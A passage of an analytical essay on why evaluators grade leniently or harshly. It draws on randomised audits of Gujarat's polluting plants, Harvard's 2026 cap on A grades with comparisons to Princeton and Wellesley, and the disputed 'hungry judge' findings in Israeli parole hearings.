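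These figures allow a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. In the old scheme, 44.3% of back-check readings exceeded the limit. Auditors must have passed at least 28.8 of those 44.3 percentage points, or 65%, even if they never failed a good reading. For particulates alone, auditors failed only 7% of plants when 59% should have failed, so the false-pass rate was at least 88%. The same calculation is less informative for the new scheme because emissions vary from day to day. Some readings will cross the limit in each direction between two visits, so false passes and false fails partly cancel out in the totals.

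There are two reasons to be careful with the 59% figure. The researchers did not choose the old-scheme plants for back-checks entirely at random, because they gave priority to auditors who also worked in the new scheme. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, whereas the colleges came unannounced. A plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards, so some low readings may have been accurate when taken. This can't easily explain why so many readings fell in a narrow band, since plants would struggle to control emissions that precisely. It also doesn't explain why the new scheme improved reporting, because auditors arranged those visits in advance too, and the plants had more reason to reduce emissions just for the visit.

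### Cleaner water from the worst plants

Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants. To isolate the effect of the audits, they left out plants that had also received extra government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new scheme. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, but the fall of 0.05 in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which obscures this difference.

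The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had been far above it, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old scheme also strongly influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

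The extra inspections seem to have had less effect on pollution. Retired board staff raised the number of visits to randomly selected plants from about two to four a year, and the board cited more of these plants for violations. In the preliminary results that Duflo and colleagues gave their funder, pollution at these plants did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that several steps still separate an inspection from a penalty.

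### Saving effort or pleasing the client

Lack of skill is the easiest explanation to dismiss. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both schemes at once. These firms reported compliant readings 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the old one. They may have sent better teams where they expected checks, and the evidence on whether their readings also matched back-checks more closely is less precise. But firms that did not know how to measure pollution would not have improved just because a different party was paying them.

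It is harder to tell whether auditors were saving effort or yielding to pressure from clients, because under the old scheme both led to the same report. The low price of audits is evidence that they saved effort. So is the gap between the back-checks and the auditors' reports, since the back-checks found more very clean chimneys. A client gains nothing when an auditor describes a clean plant as borderline, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a default figure took less work than sampling and documenting a very low reading. This pattern appeared for particulates but not clearly across all pollutants.

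Saving effort alone also can't explain why the invented numbers were so favourable. An auditor who never leaves the office can write 200 as easily as 140, but reporting the lower number kept the client and avoided questions from the board. Clients who only wanted a passing report also had no reason to pay for measurements, so they could choose auditors who skipped the work and charged less. Auditors most likely had both motives, and the market rewarded them for acting on either.

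The experiment can't show how much each part of the new scheme contributed, because every plant under the scheme received all the parts together. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win contracts. A higher fee without checks would let auditors keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

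Their cost estimates support the second point. Proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, but the average fee was only 21,000 higher than under the old scheme. The accuracy bonus alone did not make measuring worthwhile either. An auditor who invented every reading and received the lowest fee instead of the highest would lose at most 17,500 rupees, and would still be about 8,500 better off than one who measured. Unless measurement actually cost less, auditors must also have cared about something else, such as keeping their certificates or doing the job properly.

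At the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, reported pollution in the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. Plants had lost the power to choose and pay their auditors a year earlier. If the jump reflects greater accuracy, some leniency had survived that change, because auditors were still saving effort or because plants were paying them on the side.

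This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers did not randomise the bonus. They had also just shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, which may have helped on its own, and the number of firms in the new scheme had risen from 18 to 27. Reported pollution fell over each year. The researchers attribute this to cleaner plants, but auditors who started each year carefully and then relaxed could have produced the same pattern.

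Under the old scheme, an audit firm reported more accurately after the colleges back-checked one of its clients, even though the plants still chose and paid the firm. Duflo and colleagues describe this result as tentative, but it suggests that the possibility of a check mattered despite the client's influence. It doesn't show the original motive, since checks work against either one. The later section on peer grading discusses how many checks an evaluator needs.

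### The reform without the back-checks

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's agreement, which took until 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns each auditor at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed fee, but 3ie found that the board had not introduced the back-checks as of 2019. Officials still examined the reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. None of them gave a reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may be why.

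Gujarat had thus adopted roughly the combination that the experiment could not test: plants no longer choose their auditors or negotiate the fee, but nobody re-measures a random share of the readings. There is no comparison group, but India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later reviewed some of the results. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. The chimney readings in the audits did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors where plants had them. Only six of the audits calculated total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong because the auditors had not converted some of the units. The board did not ask auditors about the missing figures.

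Errors in units do not obviously help a client, so they look more like the result of carelessness or lack of skill than of pressure. The review therefore gives some support to the view that removing the client's control is not enough. But the sample is small and includes refineries and power stations, not only smaller plants like those in the experiment. CAG also does not say whether the mismatched readings were too low or too high.

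The board has since had fewer people to carry out checks, because the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018. Continuous monitors may reduce the need for visits, because they send live particulate readings from the factory. They also made an emissions market possible in Surat. J-PAL reports that participating plants polluted 20 to 30% less than plants under ordinary regulation.

India introduced independent environmental auditors nationwide in 2025. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. A new agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil-service candidates, lists random assignment as a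 main feature, but Mongabay India reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules prohibit other financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue, so it is unclear whether a plant can once again negotiate and pay for its own audit.

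## University grades and Harvard's limit on A's

American universities rarely re-mark a student's work. The person who teaches a course usually also sets the assignments, grades them and decides what counts as excellent, and no later outside exam would reveal an undeserved A. *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A grades, vows crackdown* (Willingham, 2026) cites federal figures showing that average grades at four-year public and nonprofit colleges rose by more than 16% between 1990 and 2020. Critics call this grade inflation, meaning that grades have risen without a matching improvement in the work. Harvard has documented its own rise in unusual detail, and in May 2026 its faculty voted to limit the number of A's.

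### From a quarter of grades to most of them

A's made up 24% of all grades at Harvard College in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the dean of undergraduate education. The share rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, jumped in the year of remote teaching, and then levelled off. In *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading gives a higher figure, two-thirds, because it counts only letter grades. Almost 85% of letter grades were A or A-minus.

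Harvard has a written standard. Both an A and an A-minus require "full mastery of the subject", and an A also requires "extraordinary distinction". The subcommittee treats mastery as absolute, so that a whole class could achieve it, and distinction as relative to other students. But the standard doesn't specify how rare distinction should be, and the subcommittee thinks this leaves teachers "unmoored". The standard also isn't binding in practice, because nobody routinely checks teachers' grades against it.

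### What a B costs the teacher

Claybaugh's office surveyed faculty in the summer of 2025, mainly people who ran degree programmes or taught large introductory courses. About half said they could not award the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. One described the "burdensome material preparation and rhetorical positioning" that accurate grading took. Students do not make teachers defend an A, but some challenge lower grades or treat every assignment like a legal dispute, and teachers doubted that the administration would support them.

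Low grades may also reduce enrolment. High enrolments bring teaching work for graduate students and help a department obtain new posts. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *At Harvard University, earning straight A’s is about to get harder* (2026), said that professors who kept high standards would "see their enrollments plummet". Teachers also worry about student evaluations, which became compulsory after a 2008 vote. Those without tenure fear that poor scores will lose them a job or a promotion.

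This last fear may be exaggerated. Claybaugh cites an internal analysis in which grades only slightly predicted evaluation scores and workload did not predict them at all. But teachers act on the consequences they expect, so a mistaken fear can raise grades as much as a justified one.

The survey supports more than one explanation for leniency. Defending a low grade takes effort, and enrolments and evaluations put teachers under pressure to please students. Teachers' ability to judge work may matter too, because many replaced exams with group projects and creative assignments, then struggled to tell good work from excellent work. The College had also urged teachers to remember that students were under stress, and many relaxed their requirements in response.

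### Why one strict teacher changes little

The consequences of giving a B depend on what other teachers give. If most grades are A's, a B stands out on a transcript and students avoid the course, whereas one more B would hardly matter if B's were common. Each teacher therefore has reason to match colleagues' leniency, even if all of them would prefer stricter grading. One teacher in Claybaugh's survey called this "a race to the bottom", and economists call it a collective-action problem.

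Students who fear getting less than an A make the problem worse by choosing courses that seem to guarantee one. One student told Claybaugh's office, "We are terrified of the A-". These choices push averages close to the maximum of 4.0, which makes a single lower grade more damaging. By 2025 the cut-off for Harvard's highest honours was 3.989.

Alisha Holland, who co-chaired the subcommittee, told colleagues at a faculty meeting that junior faculty, non-tenure-track teachers, women and minorities best understood the risk of grading more strictly than their colleagues (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*, 2026). The subcommittee's proposal gives no figures comparing these groups. Still, a lecturer who needs a new contract has more to lose from poor evaluations than a tenured professor, and one teacher in the survey said that honest grading felt possible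 only after tenure.

One appeal to individual teachers seems to have had some effect even with no limit in force, although the argument implies that such appeals will fail. Claybaugh's report came out in October 2025, and A's fell from 60.2% of grades in the previous academic year to 53.4% that autumn, according to student newspaper figures relayed by Fox News. Teachers may have found it easier to grade more strictly when they expected colleagues to do the same. Holland maintains that informal appeals produce small, temporary and uneven effects, and Yale's grades stayed high after the university circulated data about them. One semester at Harvard is not enough to show whether the fall would have lasted.

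### Twenty per cent plus four

Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports the results of three faculty votes. The faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each letter-graded course to 20% of its undergraduates plus four, starting in autumn 2027. They voted 498 to 157 to use average percentile rank instead of grade averages when deciding honours and prizes. They rejected a new "satisfactory-plus" grade for courses that opt out of the limit, by 364 to 292.

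A course can still avoid the limit on A's by giving only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory" grades, although CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* reported that the faculty had rejected this opt-out. The motion, set out in Harvard's Undergraduate Educational Policy Committee's *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026), requires such courses to petition in advance and excludes them from the percentile ranking. It also requires a review after the third year.

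For a class of n students, the largest permitted number of A's is 0.2 × n + 4:

| Students | Maximum A's | Share of class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

The extra four A's matter most in small classes, which the subcommittee argues often attract advanced and highly motivated students. It expects about 34% of letter grades across the College to be A's, roughly the share in 2010. About 60% of courses were already within the limit when it wrote the proposal.

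The percentile rank partly offsets the larger share of A's allowed in small classes. To calculate it for a class of n, the college counts each student's position r upwards from the lowest grade and gives students with the same grade the average of their positions. The percentile rank is then (r − 1) ÷ (n − 1), expressed as a percentage. In a class of 10 with six A's and four A-minuses, each A has a percentile rank of 72 and each A-minus a rank of 17. In a class of 100 with 24 A's and 76 A-minuses, the ranks are 88 and 38. Teachers may also submit raw scores, which would separate students with the same letter grade.

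The average rank in any class is 50, however generous the teacher. If everyone gets an A and the teacher submits no scores, everyone ranks at 50, so a lenient teacher can't help a whole class towards honours. But the ranks do not appear on transcripts, so employers and graduate schools will still see only letter grades.

### A limit on A's does not define an A

A quota limits how many A's a teacher can give, but doesn't determine which work deserves one. Suppose an expert panel could identify truly distinguished work, and found 40 examples in one class of 100 students and 5 in another class of the same size. Under Harvard's rule, each teacher may give up to 24 A's. In the first class, the limit forces the teacher to be too severe, because at least 16 deserving students must get a lower grade. In the second, it restrains leniency, but the teacher can still give 19 undeserved A's, compared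 with up to 95 without the limit.

The subcommittee would reject the assumption that 40 students in a class can all achieve distinction. It regards distinction as relative, so if students generally improve, the bar for an A should rise rather than the number of A's. The philosopher Susanna Rinard, who voted for the limit, accepts this reading. She writes in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026) that an A has become "essentially comparative", whereas an A-minus still means that a student has mastered the material.

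The quota helps define an A if an A just means being near the top of a class. But classes differ, so an A in one may represent weaker work than an A-minus in another. In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the student newspaper's editorial board argues that a common standard for grades does not require the same distribution in every course. Its example is Mathematics 55, which students enter only with substantial preparation. The subcommittee had proposed letting easier and harder versions of a course share their allowance of A's, but the revised motion left this out.

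Harvard has no reference standard that would show how much the strength of classes varies. When the subcommittee considered whether grade averages or percentile ranks treat different fields more fairly, it concluded that the answer would require "some notion of ground truth to compare against, which we don't have".

Teachers can also be lenient with the A-minus, which has no limit. A teacher with 100 students may give 24 A's and 76 A-minuses, and nobody checks whether those 76 have mastered the subject. The Undergraduate Educational Policy Committee feared that the satisfactory-plus grade could likewise become the expected default.

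The quota makes lower grades easier for teachers to give. Once a course has used its allowance of A's, the teacher can't give another, so a complaint has less force, and students can't easily find a teacher who ignores the rule. Teachers still have to justify who gets the A's, and this may influence what they measure. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that theatre, dance and media courses, where 91% of students got an A the previous year, are adding detailed rubrics. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, now gives more weight to written work, attendance and punctuality. These are easier to defend than a judgement of someone's acting, but Simpson worries about giving a B to the best performer in the room.

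Rinard tries to keep the two meanings of a grade separate. In her course on happiness, written exams with fixed expectations determine whether a student gets into the A range. Difficult multiple-choice exams then determine whether that student gets an A or an A-minus. Classmates' better results therefore can't push a student who has mastered the main ideas below an A-minus. But Rinard still sets the expectations herself, and the method depends on whether multiple-choice questions can identify exceptional understanding.

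### Earlier limits at Princeton and Wellesley

In 2004, Princeton adopted a looser policy, which recommended that each department give A-range grades for no more than 35% of course work and 55% of independent work by third- and fourth-year students (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*). A's still made up 41.8% of course grades in 2010–13, above the 35% target, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Fresh Look at Grading*. The targets probably do not account for all of the restraint in grading, because a review committee found that grades had begun to fall a year before the policy took effect.

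Princeton dropped the targets in 2014. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) reports the committee's view that people too often mistook them for quotas and that students felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's. Harvard's rule is an actual quota for each course, so it could cause more of this stress, although leaving the A-minus unlimited may reduce it. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton committee recommends end of grade deflation era* (2014) also quotes the committee's surprise that students at other universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Yale, were using Princeton's policy to recruit against it.

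Without the targets, Princeton's grades rose again. A-range grades reached 66.7% of all grades in 2024–25, according to Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026). Some professors now give the A-plus to a fixed share of top students, according to a Princeton University report, so it works as a relative grade above the A.

From 2004, Wellesley College instead limited the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses to a B+, or 3.33 out of 4. *The Effects of an Anti-grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares departments that had to lower their grades, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, with departments already under the limit. Both groups experienced the same college-wide changes, so this comparison isolates the policy's effect better than Princeton's overall figures do. Rathod reports in *Humanities, most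 social sciences grades fell* that grades in the affected departments fell by about a sixth of a letter grade.

Butcher and colleagues found that tighter grading left those departments with fewer enrolments, fewer majors and lower student ratings of their professors. The collective-action argument predicts this result when only some departments have to tighten. The lower ratings also suggest that grades affect evaluations more than Harvard's internal analysis implies. A comparison across courses can miss such an effect if, for example, the strictest graders also tend to be good teachers.

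Harvard's limit covers nearly all letter-graded courses, so students will have fewer ways to avoid it. They could still choose small classes with a higher share of A's, or courses that opt out. The subcommittee hopes that the percentile rank will make small classes less tempting and that few students will want a transcript full of "satisfactory" grades. It concedes that some students may look for light workloads instead of easy grades, but says even this would be progress.

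Another drawback of Wellesley's limit on average grades was that a teacher could make room for one student's A by lowering another student's grade. An A (4.00) and a B-minus (2.67) average about 3.33, so each A in a class at the limit might require a B-minus for someone else. Harvard's rule avoids this trade-off. Wellesley eventually abandoned its limit too, but a recent Yale report suggested a college-wide average of 3.0, which would bring the trade-off back.

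### Objections from students and faculty

Students mostly oppose Harvard's limit. In a February survey by the Harvard Undergraduate Association, 85% of respondents rejected it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. EdexLive's *85% of Harvard seniors report GPAs above 3.65* summarises the student newspaper's survey of 680 graduating seniors, in which nearly 73% opposed the limit. Yet about 48% of the same seniors said they had received at least one grade higher than they deserved.

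Many object that the limit will turn classmates into rivals. Richard Thomas, a professor of classics who voted against it, told Harvard Magazine that students in a class of 20 or fewer should learn together and that an imposed distribution would probably "breed cut-throat competition". In a class of 20, no more than eight people can get an A, so a student who helps a classmate improve could lose an A as a result. Stephanie Burt, a professor of English who supported the limit, agrees that it discourages collaboration in some courses but thinks it is still worthwhile. The subcommittee replies that students already compete, and when grades can't separate them they do so through clubs and other activities.

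The opt-out doesn't satisfy everyone whose course depends on collaboration. Federico Cortese conducts the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra, whose members win their places by audition and often rehearse eight hours a week. He told The Harvard Crimson that he was not comfortable ranking them. He would accept pass-or-fail grading only if all performance courses adopted it, because otherwise students would get less recognition for the orchestra than for a similar graded course.

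Other critics see the limit as an intrusion on academic freedom. The subcommittee answers that many teachers already feel unable to give the grades they think right. Students also fear losing places at graduate schools. Admissions deans at law and medical schools assured the subcommittee that this would not happen, and one law dean called Harvard's present grades "almost useless". The subcommittee also says it knows of no evidence that Princeton or Wellesley graduates suffered, though this is weaker than evidence that they did not.

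### Have the students improved?

A's might have become common because more students deserve them. According to The Harvard Independent, some students objected to Claybaugh's report when it came out, saying that Harvard had admitted them because they had straight A's. First-year students who entered in 2025 had a median high-school average of 3.89, though high schools may have become more lenient too. Harvard students also reported spending 6.30 hours a week outside class on each course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 in spring 2015, and more of them took five or more courses at once.

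However, hours of work are a poor measure of its quality. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026), based on about 130,000 course evaluations, found that reported workloads kept rising between 2023 and 2026, most sharply in fields that once had the lightest workloads. The share of A's had levelled off by then and later fell. The extra hours may reflect stricter courses rather than better students.

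Teachers in subjects with heavy reading report that students struggle with texts that students managed a decade ago, and say they have had to shorten or drop readings as a result. Claybaugh notes that national reading scores for final-year high-school students fell between 2015 and 2024, but Harvard's students are so unusual that the national average is weak evidence about them. Artificial intelligence complicates any comparison of recent work, since a third of the graduating seniors admitted using it on an assignment without permission. But most of the rise in A's came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain that part.

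The timing is evidence against student improvement as the main cause of the rise in A's. Students probably did not become much better in the year of remote teaching, when A's jumped, or much worse in autumn 2025, when A's fell. Rinard reports that the share of A's in philosophy rose from 30% to 66% in a decade, a large change for a university that was already highly selective. The teachers who told Claybaugh's office that they could not give the grades students had earned were admitting that they graded leniently by their own standards. This evidence does not rule out some improvement as well.

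Harvard's *“A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies” Key Points for Deliberation* (2026) goes further, stating that the recent rise in grades "does not reflect improved student performance". To test this directly, the same graders could mark a mix of essays and exam answers from 2005 and 2025 with the dates removed. Neither Claybaugh's report nor the subcommittee's proposal describes such a test.

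## Parole hearings, where refusal is the quicker decision

At the patent office, in Gujarat and at Harvard, the easier verdict was also the kinder one, so evaluators would have behaved the same way whether they wanted to please people or save work. In parole hearings, these motives would lead to different verdicts, because releasing a prisoner before the end of the sentence takes more work than refusing. A parole board that saves effort should therefore release fewer people as it tires.

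In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported a very large drift towards refusal in Israeli parole hearings. Critics soon questioned how much of the drift came from tired judges and how much from the order of the cases.

### Seven minutes for a grant, five for a refusal

Danziger and colleagues recorded 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges presided over two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge, who ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day. About 78% of the rulings concerned parole itself. The rest concerned requests such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison.

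Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. The written decisions averaged 90 words for a grant and 47 for a refusal. These averages only roughly measure the work each verdict requires, because the cases differed too. A judge may deal with a hopeless request quickly because there is little to discuss, rather than because refusing takes less work. The written decisions are somewhat better evidence, since they contain the justification for the verdict and not the discussion before it.

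The researchers counted a postponement as a refusal because the prisoner stays in prison until the board looks at the case again, about a month later. By their figures, roughly 36% of rulings were grants, 33% were final refusals and 31% were postponements, so the judges granted slightly more than half of the requests they settled. Timor and Elisha (2021), in *Long Road to Freedom*, observed Israeli parole hearings and identified postponed hearings and late documents as main causes of delayed release. A board may have to postpone when it lacks the necessary documents, but postponing is also an easy way for a tired judge to avoid a verdict.

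The same judges approved every request on which the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed, about five a day. Approval was probably the quicker verdict in those cases. The researchers excluded them because the judge had no dispute to settle, and the agreed requests may well have been stronger than the others. Still, the approvals suggest that these judges had no general habit of refusing.

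### Why nobody can check a refusal

A board makes a false pass if it releases someone who then commits a crime, and a false fail if it holds someone who would not have committed one. An arrest may reveal a false pass, but a false fail stays hidden because the prisoner is still in prison during the months that would have tested the decision. The prisoner's conduct after eventual release doesn't show how they would have behaved if released earlier under supervision.

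A board can therefore improve its visible record by refusing more people. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would be safe to release. A board that releases 40 of them and 10 dangerous prisoners has 10 visible failures and 30 hidden ones. If it instead releases only 18 safe prisoners and 2 dangerous ones, the visible failures fall to 2 while the hidden ones rise to 52. Anyone who counts only crimes by parolees will think the board has improved, although it now makes 54 mistakes instead of 40.

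In the decision model from the first section, c is negative here, and wrong refusals are very unlikely to be discovered. But the pressure account also predicts severity, because the public may blame a judge for a parolee's crime. In New York, the parole approval rate fell from nearly 60% in 1998 to 36% in 2022, a decline that Law360's *The Unlikely Friendship Helping Drive NY Parole Reform Fight* links partly to politics. A low release rate is therefore poor evidence that judges are saving effort. The same caution applies to the language-model graders of proofs, discussed later, that are harsher than people in some fields. A change within a single morning is more informative, since political pressure does not normally build up within a few hours.

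### From 65% to nearly zero

The judges stopped twice a day to eat, which divided the day into three sessions. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. All eight judges were more likely to grant a request early in a session than late.

Similar prisoners also fared differently early and late in a session. Danziger and colleagues took male prisoners with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier imprisonment, and grouped them by time served. Across these groups, judges granted 52% to 63% of requests in the first three places of a session, but 9% to 27% in the last three. Some groups contained fewer than 20 cases.

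A regression controlled for the judge, the severity of the crime, months served, earlier imprisonments and the rehabilitation plan. The odds of a favourable ruling fell by about 7.5% with each further decision that day, in addition to the advantage of coming just after a break. When the researchers included both the number of decisions in a session and the minutes elapsed, only the number of decisions was significant. This suggests that making decisions tires judges more than the passing of time does, but the comparison is weak because the two rise together so closely. The result became famous as the "hungry judge" effect, although the researchers could not separate the effect of food from that of rest and did not measure fatigue.

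The judges and their colleagues seem not to have noticed. Of 16 board members who answered a survey, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference, and the other thought release became more likely as a session went on.

The fall to nearly zero exaggerates what most prisoners faced. Few sessions ran very long, so the last points on the researchers' graph represent few cases. The graph covers the first 95% of cases in each session. According to the paper's supplement, the fall is around 45 percentage points if the graph covers only the first 80%.

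### Prisoners without lawyers came last

Fatigue is a good explanation only if the late cases were as strong as the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because cases came up in the order lawyers arrived, the lawyers waited where they could not follow the proceedings, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, challenged this account. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge and three attorneys, and collected 227 decisions from 12 more days. They concluded that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Because such prisoners get parole less often, the release rate would fall during each session and recover when the next prison's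 represented prisoners came in, even if the judges never tired. A lawyer with several clients might also have presented the strongest case first.

In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) added legal representation to their regression and maintained that the decline persisted. They also argued that too few lawyers had several clients to affect the result. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds the reply inconclusive because it does not report how much the effect shrank after the adjustment, and because the authors knew which prison the cases came from on only 5 of the 50 days. Chatziathanasiou is more broadly concerned that advocates of automated decision aids in courts often cite hungry judges as proof of human bias.

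### A judge who never tires

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that much of the pattern could appear even if the cases came in random order and the judge made no mistakes. He simulated 10,000 cases, of which 36% deserved a grant, and had grants and refusals take roughly as long as they did on average in the original study. The simulated judge worked in sessions of up to 60 minutes and postponed the next case until after a break if it looked too long for the time left.

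With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of the cases that deserve a grant would fit, compared with 46% of those that deserve a refusal. The share of grants among the cases that the judge can still hear is then

(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The grant rate thus falls from 36% to about 13% without any change in the judge's standards. The judge starts the next session with the long cases put off earlier, which raises the rate after the break. No prisoner in the simulation gets a wrong verdict, but some have to wait until after the break.

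This mechanism requires the judge to guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues say that judges got the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops after a case has overrun. The decline then disappeared, but a decline of about 15 points returned when he made neighbouring rulings slightly alike and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, which the original graph had also left out. Cases that overrun are more often long, and so more often grants, so trimming the end of a session removes too many grants.

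Glöckner concedes that scheduling can't explain everything. In his simulation, about 45% of requests were granted at the start of a session, not 65%. Putting off long cases can also hardly explain the high grant rate at the start of the day, when the judge has not just come back from a break. He estimates that scheduling could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points in the grant rate.

Others doubt that fatigue could have produced such a large effect. A fall from 65% to 5% divides the odds of release by 35. A replication project across 23 laboratories, which Glöckner cites, found almost no effect of mental depletion on later performance. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, published in Nautilus, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that no psychological mechanism could produce such a large change and that researchers should dismiss the finding. That is a good reason to distrust the size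 of the reported fall, but it does not rule out a smaller effect of fatigue.

### New hearings from the same setting

Two of the original researchers later studied the Israeli boards again. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The researchers left out postponements and did not trim the ends of sessions. The release rate fell from about 60% to about 30%.

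| Estimate | Fall within a session |
|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues, first 95% of cases | about 65 points |
| Danziger and colleagues, first 80% of cases | about 45 points |
| Glöckner's simulation, judge foresees long cases | up to about 45 points |
| Glöckner's simulation, no foresight, last 5% dropped | about 15 points |
| Meier and colleagues, all cases | about 30 points |

Each later place in a session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The median place was fourth or fifth, so a typical prisoner's chance was about 5 points lower than if they had been heard first.

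Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners with lawyers tended to come earlier. In the new data, prisoners in the first three places were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of only about 3 points in parole rates, so lawyers explain little of the decline unless they also put their strongest cases first.

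Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. The decline persisted when they removed the last cases or the last five minutes of each session. If judges had put off long cases, cases late in a session should have been shorter than early ones. They were not noticeably shorter, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. Over ten places in the order of cases, it is compatible with cases becoming anywhere from 2.7 minutes shorter to 3.5 minutes longer, whereas grants in the original study took only 2.2 minutes longer than refusals.

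This is also not an independent replication. A confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from sharing the data, and their description of the hearings has changed. In 2011 they wrote that the order of cases depended on when the lawyers arrived. In 2025 they wrote that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer.

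There is little evidence from other courts. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study of asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, the opposite of the parole pattern. They also cite a 2017 reanalysis of the original parole data, which found that judges were more likely to grant parole if they had just granted it to the previous prisoner. If granting is the more tiring verdict, one grant should make the next less likely, although a run of strong cases could hide the effect. Outside the courts, *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* attributes poor lending decisions by bank credit officers to fatigue, though lending is a different task. The officers received cases through an electronic system and could not choose their order.

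The difference in time and words between the verdicts has survived the dispute, and Glöckner's explanation depends on it, because his judge postpones grants only when they take longer. Whether fatigue makes judges choose the quicker verdict remains uncertain. A decline of around 30 points fits that idea, but also some mixture of scheduling, unmeasured differences between cases and bad temper. Meier and colleagues cite evidence that judges rule more harshly on hot days and after their college football team has lost, when refusing is no quicker than usual. None of these explanations involves judges becoming more lenient.

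### Estimating how many refusals were mistakes

If a prisoner's place in the queue is mostly luck, it can also provide some evidence about the effect of refusals. Prisoners heard late got parole less often than those heard early, for reasons unrelated to their merits, so any difference in how often the two groups later returned to prison should come from the extra refusals.

Meier and colleagues found that each later place lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 points and raised the chance of returning to prison by 2013 by 0.89 points. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of parole:

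0.89 ÷ (−1.38) ≈ −0.64

Parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by about 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. On this estimate, refusing a borderline prisoner usually did harm, and the boards were too severe.

An effect this large is hard to believe. Parole shortened a released prisoner's time inside by only about six months on average, and the plain difference in return rates between released and refused prisoners was 13 points (37% against 50%). The margin of error runs from 13 points to more than 100, and a difference above 100 points is impossible. The estimate would also be too high if prisoners with better prospects tended to come early for reasons the researchers could not measure. It also counts only returns to prison, so it leaves out any crimes that refused prisoners would have committed outside during the extra months.

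Even a precise estimate would describe only the average borderline prisoner, years after the hearing. A government could decide to release more people because of it, but the estimate could not identify which refusals were wrong, so it would not bind the judge who made them.

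## Peer grading when nobody knows the right mark

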